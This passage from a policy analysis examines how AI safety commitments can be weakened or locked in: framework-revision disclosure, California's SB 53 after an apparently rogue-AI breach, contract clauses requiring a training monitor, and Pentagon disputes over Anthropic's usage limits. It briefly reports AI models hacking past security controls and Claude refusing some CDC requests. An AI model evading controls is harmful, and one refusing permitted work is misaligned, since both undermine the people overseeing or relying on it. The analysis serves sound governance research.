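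Stating whether a change strengthens or weakens a requirement is harder than the proposal allows for. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically", but the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy did not state a direction for two of the five material changes. A developer that published a redline alone would therefore meet only half of the duty. When a change strengthens a requirement in some ways and weakens it in others, the law could require developers to report it as a weakening, as Zhu proposes, or to list each part separately, which would tell readers more.

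A complete list can also hide an important change among trivial ones. A list for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would have needed 86 entries, including the end of its commitment to pause. A short summary of the most serious weakenings at the top would help, though the developer would choose what to include. Zhu also recognises that developers might comply only formally, for instance by marking every edit without flagging the material ones.

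The duty would apply only to commitments in the framework, which might encourage developers to keep fewer there. A company could move its detailed test procedures into an internal manual, list the move once, and then revise the manual without telling anyone. It would also have less to list if its commitments were vague from the start. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks, but that would go well beyond a rule about revisions.

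The company in the example had already announced that it had removed its stopping rule, so the duty would only add one line recording the removal. Zhu's proposal targets changes that developers do not mention or mention only vaguely, and it would not restrain a developer that is open about its changes.

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. The breach had not triggered any of SB 53's disclosure rules, and OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily.

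The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident, which a developer must normally report within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the failure to cover the hack a mistake.

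OpenAI asked for two additions to California's AI safety laws. One would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The other would strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request, which OpenAI posted on LinkedIn.

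Neither addition would change the rules on revising a framework. OpenAI did not ask for a definition of "material modification" or for a list of changes. But its proposal could still limit weakening by putting a monitoring duty in the statute, which only the legislature could remove. A developer can remove a monitoring commitment from its own framework whenever it likes. The protection would depend on the drafting, because a law that merely required "monitoring" might still allow a developer to check one training episode in five.

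Several reports presented the request as a reversal, which overstates what is known. Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked for companies that follow federal or international frameworks to count as complying with state law (Lehane, 2025). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging Face* notes that the letter did not name SB 53, and describes the later request as a change of emphasis.

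The request came very late in the legislative year, and Constantin reported that it was unclear whether lawmakers could act before the session ended. It is still unclear whether they took it up. In September, OpenAI backed four other Californian bills, including one to create a system for independent safety assessments and one to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules and said that, in the meantime, it would work with other leading developers on voluntary standards. Those developers could later loosen the voluntary standards without legislative approval.

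## Contract clauses that hold a safety requirement in place

A developer can drop a voluntary standard on its own, but needs the other party's agreement to drop a contractual promise. A promise normally becomes enforceable when the developer makes it in exchange for something, such as a fee, an investment or computing power, and words it clearly enough for a court to tell whether it has been kept. A published safety framework is usually not a contract, because its readers give the developer nothing in return. A customer could turn the framework into an obligation by paying for a model on condition that the developer follows it.

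### Who could enforce the promise

A government customer could write safety requirements into its contract for a model. OpenAI has published parts of its Pentagon contract, but these mainly limit how the military may use the models rather than how OpenAI trains them.

How much a US agency can demand depends on how it buys, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* If the agency buys AI as a commercial product, the seller's standard terms are the starting point. A fully negotiated purchase leaves more room for special terms, but agencies often avoid it because it is slow. They can also use "other transactions", which are agreements for research and prototypes that fall outside the main procurement regulation and contain whatever terms the two sides negotiate. The Pentagon used these in 2025 for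 agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

An investor could make its funding or its rights depend on a safety requirement. The best-known public example that comes close is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The panel's decision would affect revenue and intellectual property, not safeguards, but the agreement shows that terms in an investment contract can depend on an outside judgement of what a model can do.

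Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft has said that the board reviews models before their first release if they reach agreed capability thresholds. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. If that is right, the investor itself skipped the safety check. Investors also profit from early releases, so it is doubtful that they would reliably enforce a rule that delays a release.

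A cloud provider can physically stop a training run on its machines. CoreWeave rents computing power to AI developers, and redacted versions of its contracts with OpenAI and Meta are available because it filed them with the US securities regulator. The contracts mostly cover reliable service, data protection and payment, but they contain the kinds of clause that a safety requirement would need.

An insurer could make cover conditional on safeguards and refuse a claim if the developer had switched them off. It would have a reason to check, because its own money would be at risk. But it would normally cap its payout, so it would have little financial reason to care about harm above the cap. This is best treated as a proposal, because it is unclear whether any insurer has written such a condition for a large training programme.

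### The Ministry of Defence's model

The UK Ministry of Defence has a procedure for putting safety requirements into contracts for military equipment, which starts before it chooses a supplier. The invitation to bid includes safety targets, and a sample questionnaire covers who will be responsible for safety, what evidence bidders will provide and whether they have faced enforcement action. The ministry should reject any bidder that proves not to be competent. A customer usually has the most bargaining power at this stage, because it can still choose another supplier.

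The contract should then specify the safety requirements, divide responsibilities between the ministry and the contractor, and explain how they will decide whether to accept a risk. If part of a system cannot meet a requirement, the guidance allows managers at the appropriate level to accept the risk, the designers to change the design, or the project to shift some of the safety burden to another part of the system. An AI developer with a weak monitor might use the last option by tightening the sandbox. If nobody had tested the sandbox, this would weaken the safety requirement while appearing to preserve it.

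The ministry generally prefers to specify a result and let the contractor choose the method. But it acknowledges that fixed rules are easier to put in a contract and "less susceptible to corruption by programme or resource considerations". It also warns that contractors can rarely show during a project that they have met a numerical safety target. In the invented example of the training monitor, a customer would struggle to prove in court that the chance of catching a harmful action had fallen below 99%, but could easily prove from the logs that the monitor had skipped four episodes in five.

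### Static and dynamic reference

A contract can set out a safety requirement in full or refer to another document that does. A static reference is to the document as it stood on a fixed date, so later edits do not alter the contract. With a dynamic reference, the contract changes whenever the document is amended. If a contract requires a developer to follow "its safety framework, as amended", the developer can weaken its obligation to the customer by editing the framework.

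CoreWeave used both approaches. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, defines the acceptable use policy as the text "in the form attached". CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta refers to a policy at a web address and attaches "a current version", so the parties could dispute whether later versions apply. The two contracts also differ in other ways that would matter for a safety requirement:

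| Subject | Contract with OpenAI | Contract with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the service | CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to change a technical specification | CoreWeave must make reasonable efforts to give notice and to consult before removing features |
| Suspension | Only in listed cases, such as court orders, binding demands from regulators and unpaid bills | At CoreWeave's discretion for emergency maintenance, security or government demands |
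| Breach of the use policy | CoreWeave can claim compensation but cannot terminate the contract | Counts as a breach of contract |
| Affiliates (companies under common ownership) | Bound if they place an order | Included in the definition of "Customer" |

A static reference, which cites a fixed version of a document, can go out of date, as Anthropic's biology tests did. A dynamic reference follows the current version, but this lets whoever edits the document change the obligation. CoreWeave's security obligations to OpenAI combine the two. CoreWeave must meet a fixed list of standards attached to the contract, and its security must also be at least as rigorous as the industry's standards for similar services. Its obligation therefore rises with industry standards, but the attached list still applies if they fall. A safety clause could similarly require compliance with a dated version of a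 developer's framework and with any later changes that strengthen it.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a contract locks in current rules or follows later changes to them. OpenAI says its Pentagon contract locks in current rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Washington Technology finds only limited support for this in the published excerpt.

### Consent and notice

A consent clause prevents one party from changing a requirement alone. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may replace OpenAI's equipment with a close equivalent without asking, as long as this does not reduce performance or security or alter a technical specification. Other changes to the specifications require OpenAI's written consent, and if OpenAI refuses, the two companies must meet within ten days to agree on an alternative. A contract could likewise let an AI developer replace a monitor with one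 that performs at least as well. It would have to name who judges whether the two are equivalent, and state that the old monitor stays on until the parties agree.

A notice clause is weaker than an approval clause because it requires one party to tell the other about a change but not to get its approval. It is still useful, since a customer cannot object to a change or demand an audit over a change it does not know about. The notice must arrive early enough for the customer to act, which in a training programme means before the run starts. If the customer learns only afterwards that the developer turned off the monitor, it is too late to monitor the training episodes that have already run.

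### Payment, audit and access

A contract can delay payments until the developer provides evidence of safety. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests asking bidders whether they will link all safety deliverables to project milestones. Suppose a customer is paying $200 million for a model and holds back $50 million until an inspector confirms that the monitor has read every episode. If the developer skips this check, the customer can keep the $50 million without going to court first, and the developer has to argue for payment.

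This gives the customer no leverage after the last milestone, and a customer in a hurry may accept a poor report. The timing of payments therefore matters. The ministry says demonstrating compliance is particularly important before people are exposed to a risk, for example in equipment trials. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a payment due before the developer's staff start using it.

Audit clauses let the customer check what the developer says. The ministry's guidance requires contractors to supply safety data in a form that auditors can use and to give the ministry's safety authorities access. The sample questionnaire also asks bidders to propose a safety auditor and show that the auditor is independent of the main contractor. This is better than no auditor, but bidders will propose people they expect to find agreeable. The customer could instead draw up its own list of auditors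 and let the bidder choose from it.

Auditors also need access to other companies that do part of the work. The ministry holds the main contractor responsible for its subcontractors and expects each subcontractor to make similar arrangements with its own suppliers. An AI developer may rent computing power from one company and buy training tasks from another, so an auditor who could visit only the developer's offices might never see the system that stores the monitoring logs.

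### Suspension and termination

A suspension clause lets one party stop work without ending the contract. For a safety requirement, the best trigger is an event that both sides can easily verify, such as a gap in the monitoring logs. A vague trigger is risky when the party that can use it has other reasons to stop the work. In May 2026, SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, and Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that it is unclear whether the contract contains such a right. If it does, Musk, who heads a competing AI company, could claim that Anthropic's models were causing harm and cut off some of its computing power.

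Musk later said that the lease ran for only 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He added that SpaceX might need the computing power back if supply became very tight. This cancellation right may give SpaceX more leverage than the clause about humanity, because SpaceX could use it without showing that Anthropic had done anything wrong.

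Termination is a more drastic threat but often a less believable one, because a customer that terminates loses the model and a cloud provider that terminates loses the revenue. It can also be slow. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave must give notice of a serious breach and allow time to fix it, and OpenAI can get more time if it is making its best efforts. CoreWeave must usually keep the service running for a further period after termination. A developer could finish a training run in that time. It could also claim to have fixed the breach by turning the monitor back on, although the unmonitored episodes would already have shaped the model.

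CoreWeave gave up the right to terminate the contract over violations of its use policy or unlawful use. Its only remedy for either is to recover its costs if others bring claims against it. The public filing does not include the policy, so readers cannot tell whether it contains safety requirements, but CoreWeave could not terminate the contract to enforce any it does contain.

### Rights for third parties

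Someone outside a contract ordinarily cannot sue to enforce it. English and American law make exceptions for third parties the contract was meant to benefit, particularly if it names them and gives them the right to enforce a term. Once a third party has accepted or relied on that right, the original parties generally cannot remove it without the third party's consent, unless they reserved the power to do so.

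A clause meant to benefit "the public" would probably fail, because courts look for an identifiable person or group and treat most members of the public as people who only happen to benefit. The parties could instead name a charity, a university or a specially created trust. It would be safer for that body to sign the contract as a full party, because its rights would then not depend on how a court applies the exceptions to the rule that only parties can enforce a contract.

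### A specimen clause and four ways around it

The following clause refers to the Safety Trustee, an invented body with no financial interest in the developer or the customer. Schedule 1 requires the monitor to review every training episode.

> 1. Throughout the Training Programme, the Developer shall meet the Safety Requirements in Schedule 1, dated 1 January 2027. The definitions and test methods in Schedule 1 are part of the Safety Requirements.
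> 2. No amendment or waiver that weakens a Safety Requirement takes effect without the Safety Trustee's prior written consent. If the meaning of a Safety Requirement is in doubt, the Developer shall follow the stricter reading until the Safety Trustee decides.
> 3. Before any other person, including an Affiliate, carries out part of the Training Programme or receives the model's weights, the Developer shall obtain that person's signed promise to the Safety Trustee to meet the Safety Requirements.
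> 4. The Safety Trustee is a party to this contract and may enforce this clause. The clause continues for five years after the contract ends, and no one may amend or end it without the Safety Trustee's consent.

**The developer and customer agree to amend.** The developer wants to save money and the customer wants the model sooner, so they agree to monitor only 20% of episodes. If they were the only parties, they could do this whatever the clause said, because the parties to a contract can generally change it by agreement, including any term that forbids changes. The specimen clause prevents this by making the trustee a party as well, so that they also need its consent. This works only if the trustee is independent and finds out about the change. Otherwise, the developer and customer could leave the text alone and quietly ignore it.

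This is the most fundamental of the four problems because the force of a contract comes from the parties' agreement. A customer can sue if it was cheated, but not if it agreed to the weaker safeguard, and the public is not a party to the contract.

Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause shows how easily two parties can drop an outside check. The expert panel announced in October 2025 was to decide when OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would end. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes this to mean that the clause is dead. The companies had ordinary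 commercial reasons to simplify their agreement, and the clause was not a safety requirement, but they could have removed a panel that protected one just as easily.

**The parties end the contract and sign a weaker one.** This is another way of agreeing to weaken the requirement. Clause 4 keeps the requirement in force for five years after the contract ends, so the developer would still owe it to the trustee after signing the new contract. The protection covers only work within the contract's definition of the training programme. If that definition is limited to one named model, the developer can start a successor under a new contract with no such clause. If it covers all future models, few developers will sign, and the monitoring rule may be obsolete by the third year, so the trustee would need to be willing to approve sensible replacements for the rule.

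**A key term is redefined.** The developer might redefine an "episode" to exclude short tasks, or raise the score at which the monitor reports an action as harmful. Either change would need consent, because Clause 1 treats the definitions and test methods as part of the requirements. Clause 2 covers reinterpretations that leave the text unchanged, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by requiring the developer to follow the stricter reading in the meantime. The drafters still have to choose sensible definitions at the start. According to documents Willison cites from press reports, Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That definition is easy to measure but bears little relation to what most people mean by AGI.

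**The work moves to an affiliate.** The developer could ask a sister company that never signed the contract to train the model without a monitor. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave lets either company transfer the whole agreement to an affiliate without the other's consent. It defines an affiliate by ownership or control of more than 50% of the voting interests, so a joint venture split equally between two companies would not count. Clause 3 avoids this problem by covering "any other person". The clause would be harder to enforce if the developer's engineers left, started an independent company and rebuilt the model from what they knew, because it covers the programme and the weights but not their expertise.

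### When breaking the promise pays

Even a well-drafted clause may fail if the developer would gain more by breaking it than it expects to lose. Let p be the probability that the developer is caught and made to pay, L the amount it would lose, and G its gain from relaxing the requirement. The clause deters a developer that cares only about money if:

p × L > G

Suppose a developer could gain $400 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing its model two months early. The customer has an 80% chance of discovering the breach and, if it does, a 75% chance of winning in court, which gives a 60% chance that the developer must pay the agreed penalty of $200 million. Then:

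expected loss = 0.6 × $200 million = $120 million

The developer's net gain is $280 million on average. Better auditing alone would not change its decision, because even if it were certain to pay the penalty, it would lose only half of its gross gain. At a 60% chance of payment, the penalty would have to exceed about $667 million to outweigh that gain.

The customer could increase the developer's potential loss by threatening to end the contract. If the developer expected another $500 million in profit from it, the total loss would be $700 million and the expected loss $420 million, slightly more than the gain. But if the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that a customer who won in court would also end the contract, its expected loss falls to 0.6 × ($200 million + $250 million), or $270 million, and breaking the promise is again profitable.

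The parties cannot always solve this by agreeing on a huge penalty. English and American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the harm or to the interest it protects. Contracts also often limit liability. The OpenAI contract caps each side's total liability at an undisclosed amount, with exceptions that include wilful misconduct and gross negligence. A similar exception would be valuable in a safety contract because a developer that switches off a monitor to save time has usually done so deliberately.

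### Why courts usually award money

If a developer breaks its promise, the customer might prefer a court order to turn the monitor back on. English and American courts usually award money instead, meant to put the customer in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise. They order performance mainly when money would be inadequate, and are reluctant to do so if they would have to keep supervising complicated work. Some other legal systems, including Germany's, are more willing in principle to order performance.

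Damages are a poor remedy for breach of a safety requirement. They suit a contract for wheat because the buyer can use the money to buy wheat elsewhere. If the unmonitored model arrives on time and works well, the customer may have lost almost nothing, so a court may award very little even though the developer has put other people at risk. The Safety Trustee would find it even harder to prove a financial loss, because it was not buying anything, but this could help it argue that damages would not be an adequate remedy.

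The wording of the requirement can also improve the chances of getting a court order. A judge may hesitate to order a developer to "maintain effective monitoring" because this could lead to repeated arguments over what counts as effective. An order not to train the model while the monitor is off is easier to supervise. The parties can state in the contract that money would be an inadequate remedy, though a court does not have to agree. Because a training run may last only weeks, the customer or trustee would need to ask for a temporary order at once, which it can do only if it has notice of the change and access to the logs.

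Withheld payments and a lock on the monitor's settings that only the trustee can release both help because they take effect before anyone goes to court.

### Contracts for software that keeps changing

Software customers often do not know exactly what they need until they have tried an early version, so many use agile contracts. Under these contracts, the team works in short cycles and refines the detailed requirements as it learns. TechFAR Hub's *Modifying Agile Contracts*, a US government guide, advises agencies to define the scope of the contract through a "product vision" or a set of broad goals. The customer and contractor can then reorder or replace individual tasks without amending the contract each time.

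This flexibility is useful for AI development but dangerous for a safety requirement that appears only in the task list. A product manager might move "review every episode" below a new feature, and the team might never get to it. The customer can prevent this by making safety requirements standards that the software must meet before the customer accepts it, instead of items in the task list. TechFAR Hub recommends agreed performance standards to guard against useless features, delays and overspending, but they could also keep a safety requirement fixed while the rest of the work changes.

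US procurement law also limits how far an agency and its contractor can change a contract after signing it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally requires a new contract for work outside the original scope. A change is within scope if potential bidders could reasonably have anticipated it before the agency awarded the contract. The rule protects competition, since an agency could otherwise invite bids for a small job and then give the winner a much larger one.

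The rule could occasionally protect safety too. Suppose an agency asks for bids to train a model with full monitoring, then agrees to drop the monitoring after choosing a winner. A losing bidder could argue that this was a different job, for which it would have bid less. Unlike the public, the bidder might have both a legal right and a commercial reason to object.

Its case would be far from certain. A court or review body would compare the change with the contract as a whole, and the loss of one safeguard might look minor if the agency was still getting the model it had asked for. The agency could make the change easier to defend by warning bidders from the start, as the guidance recommends, that its technical requirements would evolve. The agency's position would be weaker if it had listed full monitoring among the contract's main goals. The rule gives even less protection when an agency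 uses an "other transaction", which is exempt from the regulation.

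## Governments that want the limits loosened

In 2026, the Pentagon pressed two AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI signed a contract on those terms with some limits added. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. Both disputes concerned how the military may use finished models, so they bear only indirectly on safety requirements in training, but they show what can happen to a developer's limits when a government customer no longer wants them.

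### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than for commercial ones. It permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

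In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

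On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memo, he gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Tillipman reads this as covering a model's technical safeguards as well as the contract terms.

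Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

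Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled in its favour on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first statute, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary.

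By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to supply uncorrupted updates. Lin found this argument hard to reconcile with the government's conduct, since officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive settings.

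But Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's two limits. She wrote that it was free to choose another supplier, and her ruling does not prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with the company. The ruling protects a developer's right to refuse the government and criticise it without being punished. That protection is valuable, but it would not keep any particular safety requirement in place.

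The other challenge went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The ruling did not overturn Lin's decision, because this case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly.

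| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final part of the definition | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for Anthropic's criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
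| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the designation | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside and the government barred from enforcing it | Designation upheld |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such requests usually have little chance of success, but thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the second designation remained in force.

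### Why the second ruling matters for training

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning bears more directly on training than the dispute itself did. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges read the statute as concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason, so it did not matter that Anthropic had no malicious purpose.

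MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". This seems to contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy. Both could be right if Lin was describing a model already delivered to the Pentagon and Katsas was describing the choices Anthropic makes before delivery. But there was little evidence that those choices had caused trouble. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix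 the problem.

If the ruling stands, some safety requirements in training will be more open to government challenge than others. A developer that removes dangerous biology from its training data makes the model less useful for some government work, and an agency could call that manipulation. Requiring a monitor to read every training episode, or keeping the model in a sandbox, affects how the developer builds the model and need not limit what the customer can do with it. A customer might still object to the delay, but would find it harder to base a complaint on the statute.

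Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. In her view, Congress passed the law to guard against dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

### What OpenAI's contract fixes

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth announced the measures against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces what the company calls the relevant language. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to several limits:

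- The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- Anyone using AI in such weapons must first test it rigorously, in line with a Pentagon directive that the contract cites by its date, 25 January 2023.
- Intelligence work involving private information must comply with a list of surveillance laws and with "applicable DoD directives".

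OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to current standards even if the government later relaxed them. That would make the references static. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published text of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not fix the law at a given date. A reference to lawful purposes ordinarily means whatever is lawful when someone acts. Parties who want to fix the law use an express "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI has not published one. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI points out that the only real restriction beyond obeying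 the law is obeying Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where a law, regulation or policy requires human control. If the Pentagon withdrew its policy and nothing else required human control, the limit would remain in the contract but would no longer restrict anything. OpenAI's best evidence that the contract freezes the current policy is that it cites the directive by date, because there is little reason to give a date if later versions count equally. But the sentence citing the directive deals with testing, and Howard and Versweyveld read it as a description that creates no new obligation. Their reading is debatable, since the sentence contains the word "must". The unpublished part of the contract may contain a freezing clause, though OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish it.

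Howard and Versweyveld's argument is weaker where they rely on cases about contracts that later became illegal. In one, a railway gave a couple free lifetime passes to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement. The case shows that a contract cannot require what a later law forbids. OpenAI's concern is the reverse, that a later law might permit something the contract forbids. The Pentagon could obey a law allowing weapons without human control and still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's models in them. These cases therefore do not rule out a clearly worded freeze, although enforcing one against the government would raise other problems.

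After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term on 2 March that, unlike the original terms, states a prohibition directly. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. But the term opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman thinks leaves its interpretation to the government. The word "intentionally" may also exempt information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task.

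OpenAI puts more weight on its technical control. It runs the models on a cloud service with its own filters, over which it keeps full discretion, and has security-cleared staff involved. Unlike a contract claim, which can only follow a prohibited use, a filter can block the use immediately. The published terms do not cover what happens if a filter blocks something lawful, and Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the filter to give way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped the models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

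The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this arrangement legally riskier than it looked in February. OpenAI can change its filters while the Pentagon is using its models. The government first accused Anthropic of having that kind of control and later dropped the claim. If training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulation, blocking the same tasks with a filter might too.

### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

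In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. Its draft clause would require developers to allow their AI systems to be used for any lawful government purpose. Tillipman reports that it would also forbid the systems to refuse requests "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies".

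The GSA clause would take precedence over the developer's own terms. Suppose a developer's usage policy prohibits profiling people by their political views, and an agency buys the model under a contract containing the clause. The developer could still enforce the policy against other customers, but not against the agency if the profiling was lawful. Tightening the policy later would not change this.

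The effect of the GSA clause would depend largely on which policies count as "discretionary". A developer could argue that some refusals reflect a technical limitation because the model cannot handle those requests reliably, as Anthropic said of autonomous weapons. A developer's safety framework is harder to classify, because the developer chose its contents but California's SB 53 makes it binding except where this strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An agency might therefore be able to use the clause to override a safeguard that state law would otherwise enforce.

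The clause was still a draft when Tillipman wrote about it on 10 March, and it is unclear whether the GSA has since adopted it. The Pentagon does not need it, because Hegseth's memo already covers military contracts.

### A vendor's veto or a customer's purchase order

The case for the government rests on accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it does not intend sabotage. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A government that accepts Anthropic's two limits may also find it harder to refuse another company's limits, which might be less defensible.

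As an example of what worried the Pentagon, Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, commanders had good reason to dislike the idea. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

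The opposing argument is that a customer should not be able to remove safeguards through its purchasing terms. A developer that refuses to sell on certain terms has no veto if the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. The developer may also know more than the buyer about where its model fails, and deleting a limit from the contract does not make the model more reliable at the task the limit excluded.

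An "all lawful uses" term also defers less to elected legislators than it seems to. The Pentagon decides in the first instance what is lawful, and Congress has not settled many of the questions that AI raises about surveillance. Tillipman calls the result "regulation by contract". She argues that agreements negotiated between officials and individual companies lack the public debate and durability of statutes, and bind only those who sign them. For example, Altman used a social media post to announce OpenAI's amendment to the rules on military surveillance, after a boycott and an open letter from employees.

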